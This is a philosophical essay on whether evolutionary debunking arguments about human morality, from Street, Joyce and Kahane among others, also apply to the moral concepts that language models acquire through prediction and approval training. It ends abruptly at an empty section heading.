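# Debunking arguments and the moral concepts of trained AI systems

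## What does it mean to debunk a belief, and what is a trained moral concept?

A debunking argument concludes that a belief has lost its justification because the process that produced it was not responsive to its truth. Marx and Nietzsche argued this way about ideology and religion. Over the last two decades, much of the philosophical debate has concerned morality. Richard Joyce, in *The Evolution of Morality*, and Sharon Street, in *A Darwinian Dilemma for Realist Theories of Value* (2006), independently argued that natural selection shaped human moral beliefs because they helped our ancestors survive and reproduce, and that this history gives no good reason to think the beliefs match moral truths that hold whatever anyone thinks. Large language models, the systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude, now give moral verdicts too. Their moral concepts come instead from training, in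 which engineers adjust a network until it predicts human writing well, and then until people like its answers.

### Debunking a belief

Joyce imagines that you have always believed Napoleon lost the battle of Waterloo, and then discover that someone once slipped you a pill that makes people believe exactly that. Another pill makes people believe he won. Sinclair's *Belief Pills and the Possibility of Moral Epistemology* quotes Joyce's verdict that the discovery does not show the belief to be false, but is enough to put it on "the dubious list". The example is well chosen because Napoleon did lose, so your belief is true even though you had no good reason to be sure of it. A history book would have given you a reason, but the pill did not, since it would have worked the same way whatever had happened in 1815.

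Dale and Saad (2024), in *Evolutionary Debunking and Value Alignment*, tell the same story about a belief that baobab trees are native to Australia. They classify the discovery as an undercutting defeater, which is information that removes the support for a belief without showing the belief to be false. Refuting a belief requires a reason to think it false, which epistemologists call a rebutting defeater. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Defeaters in Epistemology* gives an example of each. In the rebutting case, Mary sees what looks like a sheep in a field, and the owner tells her that there are no sheep there, which gives her a reason to think her belief false. In the undercutting case, a visitor to a factory sees red widgets on an assembly line, and the superintendent explains that red lamps are shining on them to reveal hairline cracks. The visitor no longer has a reason to think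 the widgets are red, but has no reason to think they are any other colour. Kelp says of a similar case in *The Nature and Normativity of Defeat* that a surface under red light may well be red. Eyesight cannot distinguish red from white in that light.

According to a Harvard lecture handout, *The Evolutionary Argument for Nihilism* (2022), Joyce goes beyond undercutting our moral beliefs. He adds the claim that moral demands on our actions are unlikely to exist, and concludes that our moral beliefs are probably false. The handout's objection is that Joyce's support for the added claim, if it worked, would establish this conclusion without any help from evolution. That seems right. An account of a belief's origin can take away a reason for holding it, but showing that the belief is false requires evidence about the thing believed.

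Kahane's *Evolutionary Debunking Arguments* (2011) reduces arguments of this type to two premises. The causal premise is that some process explains why a person holds a belief. The epistemic premise is that this process is off-track, meaning that it produces beliefs without regard to whether they are true. Deciding what to believe by flipping a coin is an example. The causal premise alone doesn't undermine a belief, since every belief has causes. Finding a cause unrelated to truth isn't enough either, since the full history of any belief contains many. Kahane notes that Einstein might never have taken up physics if he had been a better musician, which is no objection to relativity. The off-track process must explain so much of the belief that it leaves no room for a process that does track the truth.

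Showing that a belief was useful does not establish the epistemic premise. The Harvard handout uses mathematics as a counterexample. Mathematical judgements presumably helped our ancestors to reproduce as well, but it does not follow that we would make them whether or not they were true. Joyce therefore needs an extra premise, that moral judgements would have been just as useful if they had been false. His example is John, a paranoid patient who is convinced that Sally is out to get him and would be convinced of it however she behaved. Much of the dispute over the human version of the argument is about whether natural selection is related to morality as John's illness is related to Sally. Anyone who applies the argument to a machine must likewise show that a false or distorted moral concept would have helped the network as much in training, not just that the concept it learned helped.

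Ethical beliefs are more vulnerable to debunking than historical ones. If you learn that a pill gave you a belief about history, you can check the belief in a library. In ethics, as Kahane observes, justification tends to end in an intuition, such as that pain is bad in itself. If a debunking explanation covers that intuition, it is hard to see what else could support the belief.

Debunking arguments also differ in scope. A local argument targets only some moral beliefs. For example, many people accept diverting a runaway trolley so that it kills one person instead of five, yet object to pushing one person in front of it to save five. Joshua Greene suggests that the objection comes from an evolved aversion to violence at close quarters, and Peter Singer concludes that it deserves no weight. A global argument targets every moral belief at once. Joyce's argument is global, and so is Street's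 Darwinian dilemma, which holds that people who believe in independent moral truth must either deny that natural selection has any relation to that truth or give a scientifically poor account of the relation. Kahane doubts that local arguments can stay local. Evolution explains why we care about other people at all just as readily as it explains why we care less about distant ones, so Singer's argument could also undermine his own concern for strangers. Sinclair thinks a global argument does not succeed if it aims only to undercut moral beliefs and offers no separate case that morality is false.

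### Moral realism

All this assumes that there is a moral truth to miss. Moral realism is the view that some moral truths hold independently of anyone's attitudes, including the attitudes we would have on reflection. The definition follows Street, who states it for value in general, including morality. The words about reflection matter because an anti-realist can agree that I may be wrong today about what I ought to do. She may hold, for instance, that what I ought to do depends on what I would judge once I had brought all my judgements into balance with one another, which I have not yet done. On that view the truth is independent of my present opinion but still depends on my attitudes taken together, and the realist denies that it depends on them even in this way.

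Street's example is the claim that Hitler was morally depraved. In one sense its truth depends on Hitler's own attitudes, since he would not have been depraved if he had valued peace and human rights. But the realist holds that, given what he did value, he was depraved regardless of any stance that we or he might take on the matter, now or after any amount of thought.

Naturalist realists hold that moral facts are identical with, or constituted by, natural facts, much as water is H2O, and that moral facts can play a part in causal explanations. Non-naturalist realists hold that moral facts are irreducibly normative and play no part in causal explanations.

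Kahane argues that debunking arguments in ethics rely on a hidden assumption of realism, which he calls objectivism. If our deepest concerns are themselves the source of value, they have no outside target, so it is no objection that natural selection did not aim them at one. The pill story should therefore worry a moral realist far more than an anti-realist, and Street uses this worry as a reason to give up realism.

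### How engineers make a language model

A language model begins as a network with billions of adjustable numbers, called parameters, set to random values. Engineers split an enormous body of human-written text into words and word fragments, and have the network guess each one from those before it. After each batch of guesses, an automatic procedure shifts the parameters slightly to make the real continuations more probable. This process, called prediction training, runs over trillions of fragments. The quantity that the adjustments improve is the training objective, which engineers write as a formula called the loss function.

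The network learns whatever helps it continue text, and human text is full of accusations, excuses, verdicts and apologies. No one gives it a definition of cruelty. Grzankowski, Keeling and colleagues (2025), in *Deflating Deflationism*, point out that "predict the next word" covers a huge range of tasks, and that continuing "2 + 2 =" correctly means doing arithmetic. Similarly, a model continuing a story in which one friend betrays another does better if it can predict that the other characters will be angry, and with whom.

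Prediction training produces a base model, which continues text fluently but makes a poor assistant. Given a question, it may well respond with five more questions. Approval training, usually called reinforcement learning from human feedback, turns it into something people can use. People choose the answer they prefer from each pair, a second network learns to predict their preferences as a score, and engineers adjust the language model so that its answers score higher. The training standard thus changes from what people wrote to what raters like.

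The score need not come from people. *Consistency Is Not Validity* (2026) describes training in which a model argues about moral dilemmas and then compares its own arguments in pairs, and those judgements serve as the reward. The paper notes the risk that such training selects for how an argument sounds.

### Finding a concept inside a network

Researchers who speak of a concept inside a network are making a fairly modest claim about its activity, the long list of numbers that each layer produces as the model processes a text. If the lists for texts about cruelty differ in some regular way from the lists for other texts, a simple classifier, called a probe, can learn to distinguish the two kinds of text using only these numbers. A successful probe shows that the activity contains this information, but the model may not use it. Researchers therefore also intervene by pushing the activity in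 the direction that marks the concept and checking whether the model's answers change.

Yu, Yi and colleagues (2026), in *Tracing Moral Foundations in Large Language Models*, looked for moral concepts in this way in 14 models with 7 to 70 billion parameters, half of them base models and half versions that had been trained further. They used Moral Foundations Theory, a psychological theory that divides morality into care, fairness, loyalty, authority and sanctity. To find the direction for care, they gave each model short scenarios about care, averaged its activity at the last word fragment, and subtracted the average for contrasting scenarios. They did the same for the other foundations and, as a control, for breaches of social convention. Then they gave the models Reddit posts that people had labelled by moral foundation, without the labels, and measured how far the activity for each post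 lay along each direction.

The directions separated the posts in line with the human labels. The pattern was already present in base models, and later training rewired parts of it. Adding a direction to a model's activity while it was answering shifted its moral answers in predictable ways. Yu and colleagues conclude that such models do more than mimic moral language. The experiments support the claim that the models contain an organised way of sorting cases that affects their output, but they used human opinion as the standard throughout. A model that sorts Reddit posts as human labellers do has learnt how people apply moral words, but the debunker disputes whether people apply them correctly.

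Here, a trained moral concept is an internal feature or disposition that a model acquires in training and uses to sort cases as wrong, fair, cruel and so on. The definition does not require the model to understand cruelty or to care about it.

Debunking arguments target beliefs, which makes them difficult to apply to concepts. Queloz (2023), in *Debunking Concepts*, notes that a concept by itself is neither true nor false, justified nor unjustified. Joyce imagines a second pill that gives you the concept of Napoleon and a tendency to form beliefs about him, but no particular opinion about Waterloo. Chance features of your surroundings settle which beliefs you form. Joyce thinks that discovering that you took this pill should shake all those beliefs together. Queloz explains that using the concept in such beliefs assumes that Napoleon existed, and the pill gives you no reason to assume this.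 He adds that concepts can go wrong in other ways, for instance by drawing distinctions in the wrong places. Training resembles this pill more than the original one, because it gives a model mostly general tendencies to sort things and few fixed opinions. A particular prompt then triggers a particular verdict.

Philosophers dispute whether a model's moral verdict expresses a belief. Sceptics argue that successful prediction of the next word explains a model's apparent assertions, so talk of belief adds nothing. Grzankowski and colleagues, who survey the dispute, answer that the two explanations need not compete, since neurons explain human behaviour too and few people conclude that humans have no beliefs. They argue that it can be reasonable to credit models with beliefs and desires in an undemanding sense, but they urge far more caution about consciousness. The sceptics' argument is itself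 a debunking argument from training history, though it is directed at the machine's mind rather than its morals. Someone who accepts it still faces a moral question, because a person who asks a chatbot whether an act is wrong and takes its word certainly has a belief, and how engineers trained the chatbot partly explains that belief.

### The question

The transposed argument replaces natural selection with a training objective. Its premises are that prediction training and approval training explain a model's moral concepts, and that neither process is responsive to moral truth. It concludes that neither the model nor anyone who relies on it has reason to think that those concepts fit moral truths independent of our attitudes. Does this argument succeed, and do the replies that realists give on behalf of human beings also work for machines? Little published work makes the argument in full.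 Dale and Saad ask what evolutionary debunking means for the human values with which engineers try to align AI, and Grzankowski and colleagues examine debunking arguments about machine minds. The two-premise form is Kahane's, but applying it to training objectives is a reconstruction, and each premise needs its own defence.

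## What does the Darwinian dilemma say, and which principle does it rest on?

Street aims her dilemma at claims about what we have reason to do as well as claims about right and wrong. She starts from the empirical premise that natural selection has had an enormous influence on what human beings value, and asks realists whether this influence has any relation to the independent truths they believe in. She doubts the details of her evolutionary story and warns against treating every trait as an adaptation, but she thinks the outline is secure enough to ask what would follow if it were true.

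### The influence of natural selection on our values

Some values would leave a creature with few descendants. A creature that treated danger to its life as a reason to do something would walk off cliffs and seek out predators, and one that treated kinship as a reason to do harm would attack its own young. Street therefore expects natural selection to have strongly favoured some values over others for a very long time. As evidence, she lists six judgements that people make across cultures and periods, and pairs each with a possible judgement that hardly anyone makes.

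| Common judgement | Its rare opposite | Street's explanation |
|---|---|---|
| If something would help you survive, that is a reason to do it | It is a reason against doing it | Creatures with this value survived more often |
| If something would benefit a relative, that is a reason to do it | It is a reason not to do it | Kin selection |
| We owe more to our own children than to strangers | We owe more to strangers | Kin selection |
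| We have reason to treat well those who treated us well | We have reason to harm them | Reciprocal altruism |
| Altruists deserve admiration and reward | They deserve dislike and punishment | Reciprocal altruism |
| We have reason to shun or punish those who deliberately harm us | We have reason to seek them out and reward them | Reciprocal altruism |

Kin selection is the spread of a tendency to help relatives, who carry many of the same genes. Reciprocal altruism is help that benefits the helper because the recipient returns it. Street says that if our deepest convictions had been the opposites, we would have strong evidence against her premise. She also points to chimpanzees, which protect their young and seem inclined to help others that have groomed them, shared food with them or supported their rank in the group.

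Natural selection acts only on traits that parents pass on in their genes, and nobody inherits the belief that one ought to return favours. People who disagree about it mostly do so because of culture or upbringing. Street suggests that our ancestors could inherit something more basic, an unreflective pull towards a response, such as a bird's urge to feed its chicks. These tendencies are far older than language. They later influenced the judgements that people state and argue about, but did not fix them, since culture also influences judgements and people can notice and reject their own tendencies. Natural selection therefore influenced our considered judgements indirectly. Street needs only the claim that if our basic tendencies had been very different, our considered judgements would have differed in loosely corresponding ways.

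Street illustrates this with other species. Male lions often kill cubs that are not their own, and the mothers soon accept the killer as a mate. If we had evolved like lions, we might see such killings as appropriate and not resent them. If we had evolved like bonobos, we would think sex with many partners called for in many situations. If we had evolved like social insects, we would care intensely about the community and value our own survival only as far as it helped others. Kahane notes that Darwin had already imagined people who lived like hive bees, among whom unmarried women would think it a sacred duty to kill their brothers.

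Street concludes that evolutionary influence saturates our values. Kahane finds "saturates" ambiguous, because it could mean that natural selection accounts for all our evaluative beliefs, most of them, or only many. He thinks a straightforward evolutionary explanation of all of them is extremely implausible, because values vary so much across cultures and periods. If natural selection accounts for many of them, and we don't know which, we should suspend judgement only until we have sorted them. We can already do this roughly, as Street does when she picks out the judgements that evolution explains especially well. On this view, we should lower our confidence in each belief in proportion to how much evolution influenced it. To reach a sweeping conclusion, a debunker must add that nothing that came later, such as culture or reflection, corrected evolution's influence.

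### If natural selection has no relation to moral truth

Suppose realists say that natural selection and evaluative truth are unrelated. Street compares us to someone who sets out for Bermuda and lets the wind and tides steer the boat. The boat might end up in Bermuda, but only by luck. Out of a huge number of possible evaluative judgements, natural selection moved us towards those that helped our ancestors reproduce. If these were also the true ones, that would be a fluke, which Street calls "astoundingly convenient" for the realist. Otherwise, most of our evaluative judgements are probably off track. Street thinks this conclusion is too far-fetched to accept, so she counts it against realism.

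Street argues that we cannot rely on reflection to correct for evolution's influence on our values, though she agrees that it has changed them a great deal. To assess one evaluative judgement, we have to temporarily hold others fixed and test it against them. If natural selection distorted all the judgements we started with, it also distorted the ones we use as tests. She compares this to sorting contaminated materials with contaminated tools. Reflection can make our values more consistent with one another, but they could still all be wrong.

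Street says in a note that the same problem doesn't arise in science, where we also test some beliefs against others, because we have no reason to regard our starting beliefs about the physical world as mostly off track. Her reply about reflection therefore depends on the claim that our starting values were mostly off track, and it can't be used as separate evidence for that claim. The reply supplies part of what Kahane says a sweeping argument needs, but only if evolution distorted nearly all the judgements from which reflection began. If a fair number escaped distortion, people could have used them to correct the rest.

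### If natural selection is related to moral truth

Street thinks realists do better to claim that there is a relation between the evolutionary influences on our values and the evaluative truths. The natural way to do this is the tracking account, on which natural selection favoured certain evaluative judgements because they are true and our ancestors benefited from grasping the truth. Derek Parfit suggested to her that natural selection may have favoured human beings for their ability to respond to reasons, as it favoured cheetahs for their speed and giraffes for their long necks. Street stresses that the tracking account is a scientific hypothesis, which has to compete with other hypotheses about the same facts.

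Street's alternative is the adaptive link account. A reflex pulls your hand away from a hot surface, and a Venus flytrap snaps shut on an insect. Each mechanism links a circumstance to a useful response. Street thinks evaluative judgements do the same, but through our experience of one thing as a reason for another. People who see a favour as a reason to return it tend to return favours, and that behaviour helped our ancestors to reproduce whether or not the judgement was true.

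She separates this from noticing the circumstance. To return a favour you need to know who helped you, and accuracy about this is an advantage, so she accepts that natural selection made us good at detecting such facts. Her claim that truth played no part applies only to the link between the fact we detect and the response we think it calls for.

Street argues that the adaptive link account is better by ordinary scientific standards. It is simpler, since it does without independent evaluative truths, and it is also clearer. Detecting a nearby fire or predator helps an organism because either could injure it. But some truths are useless to an organism. Most animals gain nothing from detecting electromagnetic waves of the lowest frequencies, and an organ for doing so would use energy. Irreducibly normative truths can't injure anyone as a fire or predator can, so the realist has to explain how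 perceiving them helped our ancestors. Saying only that they are true doesn't explain this.

The adaptive link account also explains more than the tracking account, which leaves it a puzzle why the true judgements are the ones we would expect natural selection to favour regardless of truth. People also have a deep tendency to treat outsiders worse than members of their own group, and few realists would explain this by saying that outsiders deserve it. Street's account explains this tendency as easily as it explains parental love, since our ancestors gained by helping relatives and those likely to repay them. It also explains why nobody judges, for instance, that the colour purple is a reason to scream, while realists can say that such judgements are false. One could object that tracking explains our corrected judgements, such as that outsiders matter equally. Street replies that we reject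 some evolved tendencies on the basis of other values we hold, which the adaptive link account allows.

Realists might refuse to compete on these terms. *Human altruism, evolution and moral philosophy* argues that if there are good reasons in ethics, and recognising them has helped to form our beliefs, then an explanation that cites only scientifically accessible causes will be incomplete and misleading, as it would be for competent mathematical beliefs. Street thinks this is still a claim about why people believe what they do, so realists who make it have entered the scientific competition anyway. The disagreement is over whether the scientific explanation leaves anything out. Those who already think that people sometimes see that cruelty is wrong will think it does, while others may find nothing missing. Neither side can settle this by adding evolutionary detail.

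Another reply is that moral insight is a by-product of more general abilities. Natural selection did not favour astrophysicists, yet some people can do astrophysics because selection gave us such abilities. Street asks how the underlying ability relates to evaluative truth. If there is no relation, it would be a coincidence that the ability led to moral insight. This coincidence would be especially unlikely if moral insight is a specialised ability, just as nobody thinks that the human eye arose complete as a side effect of something else. If the underlying ability already includes some grasp of evaluative truth, as our basic ability to model physical objects includes some grasp of physics, then realists have to explain how that first grasp arose, which brings them back to the tracking account.

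Pain is the hardest case for Street, because it seems bad whatever anyone thinks about it. She asks whether an inclination to stop the sensation is part of what makes it a pain. If it isn't, people could enjoy pain as we enjoy a massage, and it would no longer be plausible that they have a reason to stop it. If realists insist that people would still have a reason, they face the original dilemma again, since natural selection explains why we dislike the sensation of a breaking bone. If the inclination is part of pain, she says, then the badness of pain depends on an attitude, as anti-realists hold. This second step is weaker. Realists already agree that Hitler's depravity depended on his own attitudes, and they can also accept that pain involves aversion while holding that the badness of such a state does not depend on what anyone thinks of it.

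Street claims that if moral truths are independent of our attitudes, as realists hold, then any cause that shaped those attitudes either tracked the truths or did not, and realists have no third option. Defenders of third-factor explanations disagree because they think one further fact can explain both why we hold certain moral beliefs and why those beliefs are true.

### Joyce and idle moral facts

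Joyce reaches a similar conclusion by a shorter route. As Kahane presents the argument, Joyce begins with the evolution of the moral sense among our ancestors. Biologists explain why people came to think in terms of right and wrong without assuming that anything was right or wrong in the ancestral environment, so moral facts are explanatorily idle. Joyce concludes that the process that gave us our moral beliefs is independent of their truth, and that we therefore have no grounds for keeping them.

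Joyce and Street draw different lessons from this, and Kahane traces the difference to what they think realism is. Joyce thinks moral claims, unlike other evaluative claims, are by their meaning claims about demands that hold whatever our attitudes. So if he is right about their origins, scepticism about morality follows, though he thinks we may still have practical reasons to keep moral talk as a useful fiction. Street thinks realism is a view we can give up if its consequences are unacceptable, and that scepticism about all value is unacceptable. Kahane describes a bleaker possibility. If all evaluative claims are by their meaning claims about independent facts, we can't escape scepticism by giving up realism. We also can't appeal to practical reasons for keeping a useful fiction, because our beliefs about practical reasons would be unjustified too.

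In a discussion of Nietzsche, *Genealogy beyond Debunking* (Prescott-Couch 2023) distinguishes two arguments that idleness can support. The first is the explanatory argument. Its first premise is that the hypothesis that moral properties exist is not part of the best explanation of what we observe and experience. Its second is that we are not justified in believing a hypothesis that plays no such part. The conclusion is that we are not justified in believing in moral properties. Prescott-Couch notes that although this argument is worded in terms of justification, its motive is usually metaphysical, since people who make it tend to think that a thing has to explain something in order to exist. The second is the off-track argument, which has the form that Kahane describes.

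Prescott-Couch points out that the explanatory argument works with almost any naturalistic history of morality. Nietzsche traced modern morality to the resentment of the weak, while his rival Paul Rée traced it to praise for socially useful behaviour. Neither account appeals to moral facts, so either would serve the argument equally well. The details matter much more to an off-track argument, because some causes of belief are reliable and others are not.

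Prescott-Couch adds that the explanatory and off-track arguments are incompatible, so a debunker can't simply combine them. The off-track argument assumes that there is a moral truth for a process to miss, but if there are no moral properties, there is no such truth. Realists also have replies to the explanatory argument that don't apply to the off-track argument. Many philosophers are realists about subjects that they think have no causal influence, and David Enoch argues that we are justified in believing in normative truths because we can't deliberate without them, whether or not they explain anything.

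Joyce's argument combines elements of both. He starts from idleness but concludes that our moral beliefs are unjustified because their source is insensitive to truth. Street starts by comparing causal explanations and ends with an improbable coincidence. Each argument needs a principle that connects the cause of a belief with its justification. Kahane relies on an intuitive understanding of "off-track", which is enough for coin flips but not for morality, where philosophers disagree about what a process must do to be on track. In *You Just Believe That Because…* (2010), Roger White considers several ways in which learning the cause of a belief might undermine it, and doubts that learning the cause is often enough by itself.

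### Sensitivity

A belief is sensitive if you would not hold it if it were false. Kahane mentions a doting mother who admires whatever her son does, and would admire the opposite just as much. Her belief that his latest action is admirable is insensitive, and that seems to be what is wrong with it. Street borrows the word "tracking" from Robert Nozick, who made sensitivity central to his theory of knowledge.

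The test becomes awkward when we apply it to basic moral principles, such as that it is wrong to torture someone for fun. Most realists think such truths are necessary, meaning that they could not have been otherwise, so we have to consider what we would believe in an impossible situation. On the standard theory, which Robert Stalnaker and David Lewis developed, "if A were so, B would be so" is true if B holds in the possible situations most similar to ours in which A holds. If A is impossible, there are no such situations, and the statement is true by default. So it is true by default that if torture for fun were not wrong, we would not believe it wrong, and the belief counts as sensitive only for that reason.

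Judgements about particular people, such as that Hitler was depraved, satisfy the principle in a more ordinary way. Whether he was depraved depends on ordinary facts about him that we can detect, so we would have judged him differently if those facts had been different.

A debunker may reject the technicality. We can at least imagine that torture for fun is permissible while everything else in the world stays the same, and our ancestors would then have evolved the same aversion to it. This is close to Joyce's claim that moral judgements would have been just as useful if false. But the same test threatens beliefs that few people want to give up, such as the belief that there are tables. If particles arranged in the shape of a table never made up a further object, a table, we would have the same experiences and still believe in tables.

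Sensitivity is also too demanding in everyday cases. In an example from Ernest Sosa, you drop a bag of rubbish down a chute in a block of flats and reasonably believe that it will soon be in the basement. You would still believe this if the bag had snagged on the way down, so your belief is insensitive even though it is a good one.

### Safety

A belief is safe if you could not easily have been wrong when you formed it as you did. The belief about the bag in Sosa's example is safe, provided that bags rarely snag. Street's examples of lions, bonobos and insects seem to argue that our values are unsafe, since they show how different those values might have been. If moral truths are necessary, they are the same in every possible history, so our moral beliefs are unsafe only if we could easily have held different ones.

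We probably could not easily have had the values of lions. Our ancestors were social primates with slow-growing young, and Street says that the pressure on such creatures to value their lives and look after their children was overwhelming. The stronger that pressure was, the less easily we could have ended up with other values. If those values are correct, they are safe. Justin Clarke-Doane has made this argument against evolutionary debunkers. It implies that the safety principle least threatens the judgements that natural selection explains best, which is the opposite of the expected result.

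Chance threatens safety more than selection does. Kahane similarly says that a moral disposition that spread by random genetic drift would be in a worse position than an adaptation, because drift is more like flipping a coin. Beliefs that vary with time and place, such as those about how much we owe to foreigners or animals, also look less safe than the belief that parents should feed their children.

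A debunker will object that realists have assumed that our core values are true. They have, but they appeal to safety to argue that facts about evolution give us no new reason to think we could easily have been wrong, not to prove those values. For the most widely shared judgements, that argument is hard to refute.

### Independent reason to trust ourselves

Perhaps the trouble is that we have nothing outside our moral beliefs with which to check them. A doctor who calculates a dose and then learns that she has taken a drug that impairs arithmetic can't reassure herself by citing her calculation. She needs evidence that does not depend on it. Likewise, it seems no help to say that natural selection led us to care for our children and that this is fine because we should care for them.

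Katia Vavova, in *Debunking Evolutionary Debunking* (2014), argues that this demand can mean two things, and that neither supports the debunker's conclusion. On the first reading, we should give up any belief unless we have good independent reason to think we are reliable about its subject. But we have no such reason to trust sense perception as a whole, because every test of our senses uses our senses. The principle would therefore undermine our belief in evolution along with our moral beliefs.

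The weaker demand is that we should give up a belief when we have good independent reason to think we are mistaken. The drug gives the doctor such a reason. We also have one in the case of Joyce's pill, because we know enough about history and pills to see that a belief caused by a pill is unlikely to match what happened. But to conclude that natural selection probably led us astray about morality, we need some idea of what morality requires and how this differs from what natural selection favoured. If we have set aside every moral belief, we have no such idea, and for all we can say, morality might consist of exactly what natural selection favoured.

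So the weaker principle works best for narrow targets. We can hold on to our other moral beliefs while we examine our attitude to outsiders, and so conclude that evolution gave us a bias against them. As the target widens, we have fewer beliefs left to show that anything is wrong, and when it includes all of morality we have none. Kahane's doubt that local debunking can stay local is a problem even for narrow targets, since the judgements we use to expose the bias have evolutionary origins too.

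Street's argument may also prove too much. She says in a note that she thinks the dilemma extends to reasons for belief, though she does not argue for that claim there. Kahane mentions the reply that if a global argument undermines our standards for good reasoning, it also undermines the reasoning that supports it.

### Coincidence

Street's own wording suggests another principle, that we should not keep a set of beliefs if, according to our best overall account of the world, nothing explains why they would be true. Against realists who deny any relation between natural selection and evaluative truth, she says that a match between our values and the truth would be an incredible coincidence. She does not ask what we would believe if morality were different, or demand that we show from outside that our moral faculties are reliable.

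This principle does not undermine perception. Our ancestors formed beliefs about fires and predators partly because there were fires and predators, so the facts help to explain the beliefs. We rely on perception when we give this explanation, and Street allows that. She objects to realism because we can find no comparable link between moral facts and moral beliefs, even if we keep all our beliefs, including our moral ones. Her argument is therefore best read as one about coincidence, which also explains why she spends so much effort on the comparison with the tracking account.

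Realists can question whether a match between our evaluative judgements and the moral truths would be a coincidence. Street thinks it would be improbable because there are so many possible judgements and so many possible truths. But if basic moral truths are necessary, they could not have been different. And if natural selection was always going to give creatures like us roughly the values we have, our moral beliefs were unlikely to be different either. If both are true, it is unclear in what sense the match was lucky.

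Clarke-Doane and Dan Baras develop this thought in *Modal Security* (2021). Their principle is that if evidence undermines a belief without directly counting against its truth, it must give us reason to doubt that the belief is sensitive or safe. If this is right, an unexplained coincidence does not undermine a belief by itself. Evolutionary debunking arguments would then fail against realists about necessary moral truths, unless they showed that we could easily have had different moral beliefs.

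One kind of case is awkward for the principle. Suppose someone fitted you at birth with an implant that makes you certain that 7,919 is prime. The implant can't malfunction, and nobody could easily have set it differently. The number is in fact prime and could not have failed to be, so your belief is sensitive by default, and it seems safe too. Yet if you learnt about the implant and had no other evidence, it would be odd to remain certain. The problem seems to be that the number's being prime has nothing to do with your belief that it is.

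Clarke-Doane and Baras think they can answer the strongest objections to their principle, and they note that much depends on the generality problem, the question of how broadly to describe the method that produced a belief. If the method is to accept this implant's output about this number, it can't go wrong, but if it is to accept any implant's output, it could easily go wrong, and the belief is unsafe. The same choice arises for morality. Trusting a human sense of right and wrong may be a safe method, but if the method is to trust whatever values natural selection happens to give a species, Street's lions and insects become relevant again, because creatures using that method arrive at incompatible values.

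Only a view about whether the facts explain the beliefs seems able to settle how to describe the method. The implant therefore seems a real difficulty for modal security, and the demand for an explanation holds up better than the other three principles. But that demand alone does not establish scepticism. Realists can meet it by explaining why moral beliefs match the moral facts, and unless Street can forbid them to use any moral premises, the dispute depends on whether their explanation is good.

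This principle applies to more than natural selection. Street says at the end of her paper that one could construct the same dilemma from any causal influence on our evaluative judgements if two conditions hold. The influence must be extensive enough that treating it as a distortion leads to scepticism, and there must be a scientifically better explanation than any tracking account realists offer. She thinks the best causal explanations of our values, Darwinian or not, never include independent evaluative truths, so any good scientific explanation of those values is a problem for realism.

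## How does the argument run when a training objective takes the place of natural selection?

Training a language model seems to meet Street's two conditions for a causal influence that raises the same dilemma as natural selection, so her argument can be restated with a training objective in place of natural selection.

1. The training objective explains most of the content of a model's moral concepts.
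2. The objective rewards a moral concept for helping the model to predict human text or please human raters, whether or not the concept fits moral truths that are independent of our attitudes.
3. So the best explanation of why the model has these concepts is that they are useful for predicting or pleasing people. Moral truths play no part in it.
4. If moral truths play no part in the best explanation of a concept, the fact that a model has learnt the concept gives no support to claims about those truths.
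5. So trained moral concepts give no support to claims about moral truths that are independent of our attitudes.

Steps 1 and 2 have the form of Kahane's causal and epistemic premises. Step 3 adapts Street's adaptive link account, and step 4 applies the principle that something should explain why our beliefs would be true. The application to training is a reconstruction. Like the story of the Napoleon pill, the argument undercuts beliefs without showing that they are false. A trained concept of cruelty may fit the moral truth exactly, but the training gives us no reason to think so.

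Researchers can check parts of step 1 directly. Šekrst (2026), in *Who Put the I in AI?*, traced the formula language models use to deny having minds. It was almost absent from the vast body of text the models first trained on, but common in the small set of example dialogues engineers used afterwards. So training can give a model very specific content, and researchers can find the source by searching the data, which nobody can do for our ancestors' values. Moral concepts have no such narrow source, because moral talk appears throughout the initial training text.

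The loss function supports step 2. In prediction training, the loss for each fragment of text is −ln *p*, where *p* is the probability the model gave to the fragment the writer actually used. Suppose a story describes how a man treats his dog, and the writer calls the treatment "cruel". If the model gave "cruel" a probability of 0.9, the loss is about 0.11, and if it gave 0.1, the loss is about 2.3. The formula contains nothing about what the man did or whether it was wrong. If the writer had used "firm" instead, training would have pushed the model towards "firm".

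Rewarding moral argument doesn't obviously change this. *Consistency Is Not Validity* found that after a model was trained on its own judgements of which moral arguments were better, its answers had fewer caveats and more statements about what people are obliged to do. A model can become more decisive in this way without its verdicts becoming more accurate.

### Natural selection and training compared

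| | Natural selection | Training |
|---|---|---|
| What varies | Genes across a population, through chance mutation and recombination | The parameters of one network, which a procedure adjusts in a calculated direction |
| What persists | Genes whose carriers leave more descendants | Adjustments that make real text more probable or raise the score for answers people like |
| Pressure on moral content | Indirect, through behaviour and survival | Direct, on moral words and verdicts |
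| Designers | None | Engineers choose the text, the raters and the formula |
| Place of moral opinion | A distant result of the process | The standard that the process uses |

Of the differences between natural selection and training, the way variation arises matters least. Natural selection acts on random mutations, while the training procedure calculates how to change every parameter at once. But Street's argument depends on what the process favours, not on whether variation is random, and a calculated step towards better prediction is no more sensitive to moral truth than a useful mutation.

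The causal premise is stronger for trained models because training shapes their moral concepts more directly than natural selection shaped ours. Natural selection influenced our considered judgements only indirectly, which leaves a gap in which, as Kahane notes, culture or reflection may have corrected its influence. Training leaves no such gap, because the objective scores the model on the sentences in which people condemn and excuse one another. But those sentences already contain the results of human culture and reflection, so prediction training starts from material that natural selection never had. Whether it passes on any human insight is a separate question.

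Training also has designers, who might care about moral truth. Lu (2026), in *Meta-ethics and AI*, says that what people call AI ethics reflects the moral principles of the engineers, who decide which values their products should follow, even though they often can't predict what a system will do in a particular situation. The engineers' influence doesn't by itself make training off-track. Suppose a geographer who knows where baobabs grow made a pill that gives people true beliefs about where they grow. Someone who learnt this would have no reason to doubt the beliefs. So a debunker has to ask what the designers know and whether they succeed in passing it on.

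Dale and Saad distinguish the correct goal for an AI system, the goal its creators intend, and the goal they actually specify. Creators can be mistaken about the correct goal, and can also fail to express the one they intend. They could tell a system to do whatever the true moral theory requires, but Dale and Saad point out that many moral notions are hard to formalise or measure, whereas social scientists have well-established ways of measuring preferences. This gives engineers a practical reason to use human opinion as the standard, even if they would prefer to use the truth.

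Lu describes how AlphaGo and its successors learnt first from human players and later by playing against themselves, and found strategies that professionals went on to study. Lu suggests that a future AI might similarly develop an ethics of its own. But the rules of Go determine who has won, whatever anyone thinks of the moves, so self-play could expose human mistakes. Moral training has no comparable independent test, so if a model departs from human opinion because it has understood something people missed, the objective will usually score the departure as an error.

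### Tracking moral practice

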